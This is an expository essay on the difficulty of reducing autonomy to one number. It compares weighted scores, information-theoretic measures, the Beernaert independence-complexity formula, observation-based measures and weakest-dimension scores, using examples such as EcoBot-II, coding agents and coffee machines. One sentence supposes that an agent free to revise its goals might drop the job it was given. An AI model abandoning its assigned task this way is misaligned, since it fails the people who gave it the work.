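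Ranking living things by autonomy also requires deciding how much each dimension counts. *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design* (Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues, 2018) cites the engineer Bruce Clough's view that a bacterium is more autonomous than a toddler. A toddler can solve many more problems but would not survive long alone, so Clough's ranking makes sense only if looking after oneself counts for much more than intelligence.

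Comparing systems without weights also causes problems, because a trivial advantage on one dimension can block an otherwise obvious ranking. A toy car with disposable batteries might score 0 for tasks, 0 for goals and 1 for energy, since it carries its own energy supply. The coding agent scores 0 for energy, so without weights it does not rank above the toy car, although almost everyone would call it more autonomous.

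### Scores without a common unit

Besides the problem of weights, the scores have no common unit. METR measures the length of tasks in hours, while the four degrees of energy autonomy only rank robots. Nobody knows whether the step from using a charger to harvesting sunlight is as large as the step from harvesting sunlight to finding food.

The numbers for such steps are therefore arbitrary as long as they keep the same order. Someone who thought that making electricity from food was a huge advance could give EcoBot-II 12 for energy instead of 3. With the first set of weights, its total would rise from 1.2 to 3.0, above the coding agent's 2.6. The ranking would change even though the weights and the facts about both machines stayed the same.

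Dividing every score by the best score so far would remove the units, but an agent's score would then fall whenever a better agent appeared. If the best agent can complete 16-hour tasks, it scores 1. When a new agent can complete 32-hour tasks, the old agent's score drops to 0.5, although its abilities have not changed.

Some dimensions may not come in degrees. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden wrote in 1996 that autonomy "has several dimensions, and many gradations", and Froese and colleagues adopt this view, but researchers still dispute whether it holds for self-production. If it does not, self-production would add a fixed bonus to a weighted total, which every bacterium would get and no robot would. The size of the bonus would determine whether a robot could ever outrank a bacterium, and no measurement could show what size is right.

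### Separate dimensions that affect one another

In *The Autonomy of Technological Systems and Responsibilities for their Use*, Sartor and Omicini (2016) distinguish three dimensions of autonomy. They call them orthogonal, meaning that a system can have very different levels of autonomy on each. A single number can hide these differences, which would matter less if the dimensions usually rose and fell together.

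The first dimension is independence, or how long a system can act without outside direction. The second is cognitive skill, especially the ability to gain new knowledge when the designer's knowledge is incomplete. The third is cognitive architecture, or how far a system's internal states and standards shape its response to what it senses. Sartor and Omicini connect these dimensions with three rival definitions of autonomy, including Bekey's for the first and Russell and Norvig's for the second. Each definition may therefore be correct about one dimension and wrong only when treated as a definition of autonomy as a whole.

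Vernon and Vincze divide robot autonomy into two dimensions. Strength of autonomy is a robot's ability to cope with unpredictable tasks and surroundings, and degree of autonomy is the extent to which it works without human assistance. They draw the two as the axes of a plane. A robot that follows a painted line has a high degree of autonomy but little strength, while one that searches a collapsed building with an operator's advice has more strength and a lower degree. Averaging the two values could give both robots the same score and hide this difference.

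Dimensions can be separate in this sense and still affect one another. EcoBot-II's fuel cells produce far too little power to run a modern AI model, so its energy supply limits how well it could plan. A better supply would raise its energy score directly and might later raise its task score. However, an agent that became free to revise its goals might drop the job it had been given, and a test of task completion would record this as a failure.

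One strength can also make up for the lack of another. In an opinion piece, *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, Lodwich (2016) imagines a huge armoured animal with very basic intelligence that fights off a group of smaller, much cleverer attackers. Because the animal's strength lets it keep control of itself, Lodwich concludes that intelligence alone cannot define levels of autonomy. A weighted sum lets one strength offset the lack of another to some extent, but always at the same rate, even though armour that helps a lot against small attackers is useless in a drought.

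Combining ability and latitude in one score also hides whether a machine needs more latitude or less. Suppose one machine scores 4 for ability and 1 for latitude, like the early Mars rovers, and another scores 1 for ability and 4 for latitude. Both average 2.5, but the first needs more latitude because its abilities are being wasted, and the second needs less because it may do serious damage. Bradshaw and colleagues plot the two dimensions on separate axes and describe the designer's main challenge as raising both while keeping them in balance.

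### Where the system works and where it ends

A score also depends on the task and the surroundings. Lodwich imagines a fish that always swims at the same speed and depth, and thrives only until the currents change. Beernaert and colleagues suggest saying that a system "operates autonomously" at a task instead of calling it autonomous.

It is also often unclear where a system ends. Lodwich says that a vacuum cleaner by itself may have no autonomy, because it wears out and can do nothing about it. But he also considers vacuum cleaners and their users as one system. People find the machines useful, so they keep making new ones, and the combined system keeps itself going. He raises the level from 0 to 1, on a scale that runs to 6, though the vacuum cleaner hasn't changed.

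Widening the boundary can make almost any system seem more self-sufficient. A coding agent cannot supply its own electricity, but a system that includes the agent, its host company, the power stations and the chip factories mostly can. A system that includes the whole Earth needs little from outside except sunlight.

Choosing the system's boundary to suit the question settles some cases but not others. If the question is how much a machine depends on people, the people have to be outside the boundary. That settles the case of the vacuum cleaner, but not whether the boundary should include the program that checks Claude Code's actions in auto mode, which is neither a person nor part of the model.

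*The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proposes finding the boundary from data. The method starts with measurements of many small parts over time and tries different groupings. A group is a good candidate for an individual if its past carries a lot of information about its future. A random collection usually fails because its parts do not behave in a coordinated way.

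The method allows one individual to contain others, as a colony contains ants, and some individuals are more distinct than others. It could find several good boundaries for the same machine. A coding agent's notes file carries information from one session to the next, so it might belong inside the agent. But the company's records also carry information forward, and the company might be a larger individual that contains the agent. The data could show that both groupings are real, but a person would still have to choose which one to score.

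### An information-theoretic measure

Some researchers have tried to avoid separate scores and weights by defining autonomy mathematically. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective*, offered what they called a tentative measure. It is based on how well a system's present state predicts its next state, once the history of its environment is known. In the notation of Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, with times written out, the formula is

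A_m = I(S(t+1) ; S(t) | E(t), E(t−1), …, E(t−m))

where S is the system's state, E is the environment's state and m is how many earlier steps of the environment's history to include. I is the conditional mutual information, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the next state disappear when someone who already knows the environment's history also learns the system's present state. Learning the result of a fair coin toss removes one bit of uncertainty.

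Two lamps show how this works. The first is on only while somebody holds down a button. Anyone who knows whether the button will be held down can predict whether the lamp will be on. Knowing whether the lamp is on now doesn't improve that prediction, so its autonomy is 0 bits.

The second lamp switches between off and on each time somebody presses the button. Suppose a person tosses a coin every second to decide whether to press it. An observer who knows only whether the person just pressed the button cannot tell whether the lamp will be on or off, and so has one bit of uncertainty. Learning the lamp's current state removes that uncertainty, so the lamp's autonomy is 1 bit. The measure reflects that the lamp's next state depends partly on something inside the lamp.

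Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, found a similar difference in a harder task. Small artificial agents, produced by simulated evolution, had to follow a path on which symbols marked the turns. Each symbol always meant the same direction for some agents, but for others the meanings changed at random between trials, so an agent normally had to learn and remember what a symbol meant. Among the agents that completed every path, the measure was close to 0 bits when the meanings were fixed and about 1 bit when they changed. With two symbols, that 1 bit probably corresponds to the one fact the agents had to remember. A 2009 research summary by Bertschinger also describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

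It is debatable whether memory of this kind should count. If an observer knew that the second lamp was off at the start and had counted every press, they could work out its present state, and the lamp's autonomy would fall to 0 bits. Albantakis points out that the agents' 1 bit might also disappear if the measure included a longer history, because they learned the meaning of the symbols from their environment. With a long enough history, the measure might capture only random noise inside the system. Albantakis argues against ignoring memory completely, because it frees a system from having to react to its immediate surroundings. That seems right, but there is still no obvious value for m.

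The formula also assumes that the environment affects the system and not the reverse. When a system has full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend a second measure that ignores the environment's history:

A* = I(S(t+1) ; S(t))

For the second lamp, this gives 0 bits instead of 1. The coin makes the lamp equally likely to be on or off next, whatever its present state, so the present state helps predict the next one only in combination with the button. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that such combined effects are a problem, because neither the system nor the environment alone causes them.

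Most AI agents both affect their surroundings and respond to them. A coding agent changes a file, and the changed file affects its next action. Observation alone may not show whether the agent or its surroundings caused a pattern. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of the measure that requires knowing how the parts of the system interact, but it does not solve the problem of combined effects. Aguilera and Di Paolo (2018), in *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit*, add that measures based on correlations over time make it difficult to find the boundary between a system and its environment.

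Results also depend on what happens to the system during observation. *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition* (2025) points out, about a related measure, that the observed states depend on how the system and environment started and how long the observation lasted. If nobody presses the second lamp's button, the lamp stays off, so there is no uncertainty to remove and its autonomy is 0 bits.

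A more serious problem is that simple machines can get high scores. Consider a clock whose only hand jumps from one hour to the next. Its environment does not affect it, and each position determines the next. If all 12 positions are equally common, its autonomy is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits, by either formula. That is more than three times the score of the agents that had to remember what the symbols meant. Adding a minute hand would raise the score to about 9.5 bits, although nobody would say the clock had become more than twice as autonomous.

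The measure therefore captures how much a system's own state determines what it does next. It does not cover whether the system does anything difficult or, in the case of a clock, who winds it and who decided that it should show the time.

### Why better data did not produce one measure

These problems may remain even when researchers know everything about a system. Albantakis compared many candidate measures on 97 agents that had all completed the same paths, and knew almost everything about how those agents worked. Each agent had at most four internal units between its sensors and its motors, and Albantakis knew exactly how each unit was connected.

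The measures still gave different results. Bertschinger and colleagues' original measure hardly varied among agents that faced the same version of the task, while a causal version, which Albantakis calculated by setting the agents to all their possible states, varied considerably. Another measure, which captures how much an agent's internal units contributed directly to its actions, did not correlate with any of the other proposed measures of autonomy, and one agent scored high on it but low on two others.

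Albantakis groups the measures by what they capture: how much a system determines its own internal states, whether it forms a whole distinct from its environment, and whether its actions come from within. On this view, two agents that behave identically can differ widely in autonomy. Someone who cares only about behaviour could reject the measures that depend on internal structure, but choosing that definition of autonomy would not show that it is the correct one.

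The study covered only small agents whose structure stayed fixed during their lives, and it left out self-maintenance. Adding energy supply or repair would probably produce more disagreement. Boden (2008), in *Autonomy: What is it?*, had already warned readers of a journal issue on autonomy not to expect all attempts to clarify the concept to be equivalent, or even consistent.

### Independence and complexity

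Beernaert and colleagues wanted a number that designers could use. They define autonomy as a combination of independence and the complexity of the task:

α = I × (1 − e^(−C/λ))

Here α is autonomy, and I is independence, the share of interactions in the task that the system starts itself. C is the complexity of the task, and λ is a benchmark based on the most complex tasks current technology can manage. The term in brackets is 0 for a task with no complexity and approaches 1 as complexity grows, so autonomy can get close to 100% but never reach it.

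Their example is a coffee machine that uses capsules. They list who or what starts each interaction and how long it lasts. The user fetches and places the capsule and cup, turns on the machine and selects the strength. The machine heats the water, then brews and dispenses the coffee. The interactions add up to 125 seconds, of which the machine starts 90, so its independence is 90/125, or 72%. With a complexity of 0.5 and a benchmark of 1, its autonomy is

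0.72 × (1 − e^(−0.5)) = 0.283

or 28.3%. The user has a complexity of 1, because people make more choices, but an independence of only 28%. That gives the user an autonomy of 17.7%. By this formula, the machine is more autonomous at making coffee than the person who decided to have some.

The formula is still useful for comparing designs. If the machine fetched its own capsules and cups, its autonomy would rise to 38.6%. If it instead chose a suitable coffee for each user, its autonomy would rise to 45.5%. Making both changes would raise it to 62.1%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. Multiplying the two factors captures an interaction that a weighted sum would miss, because more freedom to choose adds more autonomy when the machine does more of the work.

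However, the result depends heavily on the complexity value C, and Beernaert and colleagues describe their way of setting it as subjective. Setting the original machine's complexity at 2 instead of 0.5 would raise its autonomy score to 62.3%, slightly more than both improvements together achieved. The benchmark λ also rises as technology improves, so an unchanged machine's score falls over time. In one of their examples, doubling the benchmark would reduce a system's score from 46% to about 36%.

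The list of interactions includes the capsule, mug, water and coffee but not the power socket, so a coffee machine that made its own electricity would get the same score as one plugged into the wall. Adding the electricity company to the list would mean deciding whether a constant supply of current counts as one interaction or thousands. The formula also assumes that the system performs well enough. Without that assumption, a designer could raise the score just by removing the user's controls, even if the machine then made no coffee.

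### Judging a machine by watching it

Both measures require knowledge that an outsider may not have. Someone who sees an unknown drone cannot inspect its wiring or list its interactions with its operator. Pittman therefore proposed a measure based only on observable actions. One possible use is defence against autonomous machines.

The observer records the machine's actions and compares them with a table of human actions for the same situation. The comparison uses edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose a human driver would signal, brake and turn, but a car brakes, signals and turns. Replacing the first two actions makes the sequences match, so the distance is 2 if each replacement counts as one change. In Pittman's scheme, this corresponds to level 2 out of 5. The result is only a minimum level, because the machine may have abilities it did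 not use while observed.

This approach is appealing because it needs no help from the manufacturer. But Pittman illustrates it without testing it on real machines, and it seems to have a basic flaw. If a car drove exactly like a human, its distance would be 0, which would put it at level 1, while a badly programmed car that did things in a strange order would get a higher level. The observer would also give the same score to a car driven by remote control and a car driven by an onboard computer if both took the same actions.

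Pittman also reviews measures that use more information. One, from Meakin (2021), is roughly based on the share of changes in the environment that a system handles without its supervisor. If a delivery robot encounters 100 changes and its supervisor steps in five times, the share is 95%. This is a sensible measure of unsupervised operation, but it does not account for how difficult the robot's surroundings are or whether the robot can charge itself.

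### The best case for one number

These objections are weaker when everyone agrees on what the number is for. Suppose a warehouse manager wants robots that take up as little staff time as possible. Robot A charges itself, but each week it needs 50 minutes of help when it gets stuck and 25 minutes of repairs. Robot B needs 10 minutes of help, 15 minutes of repairs and 35 minutes of charging. Neither is better on every dimension, but B suits the manager better because it takes 60 minutes of staff time a week and A takes 75.

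Autonomy in general has no common unit, but the warehouse can count minutes of human work and does not have to invent any weights. If a mechanic costs more than a warehouse worker, the warehouse can count wages instead. Beernaert and colleagues suggest something similar for systems with several tasks, weighting each task by how often it occurs, how long it takes or how critical it is.

The total can still be misleading outside the warehouse. Choosing a robot's purpose may take a manager one minute a year, and switching it off takes a second, yet both actions give people more control over the robot than an hour of repairs does. Although the total is a good measure of how much work a robot saves, it is a poor guide to how far the robot governs itself.

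Another approach is to score a machine by its weakest dimension. This suits a machine that has to work where nobody can reach it, because the first thing to run out ends the mission. The score is the shortest of three times: how long the machine could run before it needed more energy, a repair or new instructions. If a seabed sensor has power for 400 days, should run for 700 days without repairs and needs new instructions every 90 days, its score is 90 days. No weights are necessary, because all three figures are in days.

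This rule would give Perseverance a low figure. Its power supply should last many more years, but engineers plan each day's activities, and without them the rover would probably stop doing useful new work within days. Doubling its plutonium would not change that figure, but software that could plan a month of work might raise it to a month. The rule is therefore useful for deciding what to improve next.

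Using the lowest score as the overall score is much less useful for comparing machines in general. The coding agent scores 0 for energy and EcoBot-II scores 0 for goals, so they tie at 0 along with most other machines. Counting in days avoids some of these ties but has no natural way to include goals, because a thermostat can run indefinitely without ever choosing a goal of its own. That omission matters when comparing a seabed sensor with an ideal of full autonomy, although the sensor's owner can safely ignore it.
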